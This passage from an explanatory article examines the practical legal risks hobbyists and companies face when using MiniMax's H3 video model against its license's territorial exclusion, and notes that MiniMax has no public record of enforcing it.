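A hobbyist who runs H3 at home faces little practical risk from MiniMax. The company can't see what they generate and would have trouble proving a loss, since the formal license has no published fee. US copyright law allows fixed damages without proof of loss, but only if the owner registered the work in time. MiniMax would spend far more on lawyers than it could expect to recover.

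The hobbyist's main legal risk comes from the clips they make. Someone who publishes a fake sexual video of a neighbor can be prosecuted, or sued by the neighbor, whether or not MiniMax enforces its license.

A company's use of H3 is easier to detect, because a commercial product that follows the license's rule on showing the model's name discloses that it uses H3. If the product operates in an excluded territory, such as the United States, anyone can ask the company to show its formal license.

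A company also has more to lose. MiniMax could claim the fee it would have charged, using the prices Comfy quotes for commercial licenses to estimate its loss. It could also close the company's API account, which would cut off its access to the prompt and 2K modules.

MiniMax may never need to enforce the exclusion itself, because other people will do it. Atlas Cloud's guide opens with a scenario in which an agency sends a finished advertisement to an American client, whose legal reviewer refuses to use it because the license excludes the United States. The reviewer is wrong, because the agency used the API. If the agency had used the downloaded weights, the refusal would have been correct, and the agency would have lost the sale without hearing from MiniMax.

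Investors often ask a startup's founders to guarantee that the company has the rights to its technology. Founders in London who built their product on H3 without a formal license could not honestly sign that guarantee. A buyer of the company might lower its offer or insist that the founders replace the model first.

MiniMax can complain to app stores and hosting companies without going to court, because they have their own rules about using other people's material. Meta did this in March 2023, when it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program for downloading leaked copies of its LLaMA model, and GitHub removed the program. MiniMax could send Hugging Face a similar notice about a modified H3. The developer could argue that copyright doesn't cover model weights, but a small company may not want to pay for a legal dispute.

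### The enforcement record

Coverage of H3 through early December 2026 includes no reports of MiniMax suing anyone, sending a takedown notice or closing an account over the territorial limit. MiniMax may have sent warnings that were never made public. But by early December H3 had been available for four months, and modified versions with hundreds of thousands of downloads were still on an American website.

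AI licenses commonly go unenforced in court. Henderson and Lemley found in 2024 that developers had suspended some accounts for breaking their terms, but that none had gone to court for money or an order to stop.

MiniMax has good reasons not to sue. The developers it would sue have made H3 faster and easier to run, and a lawsuit against one of them would discourage the rest. Losing would be worse, because a ruling that copyright does not protect H3's weights would also weaken the $20 million revenue limit and the licenses that Comfy sells.

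The exclusion will help MiniMax less in the Hollywood lawsuit if the company never acts against Americans who ignore it. MiniMax could strengthen its position without suing anyone by adding a gate to the download page, as the developer of *FastH3 Live* did.
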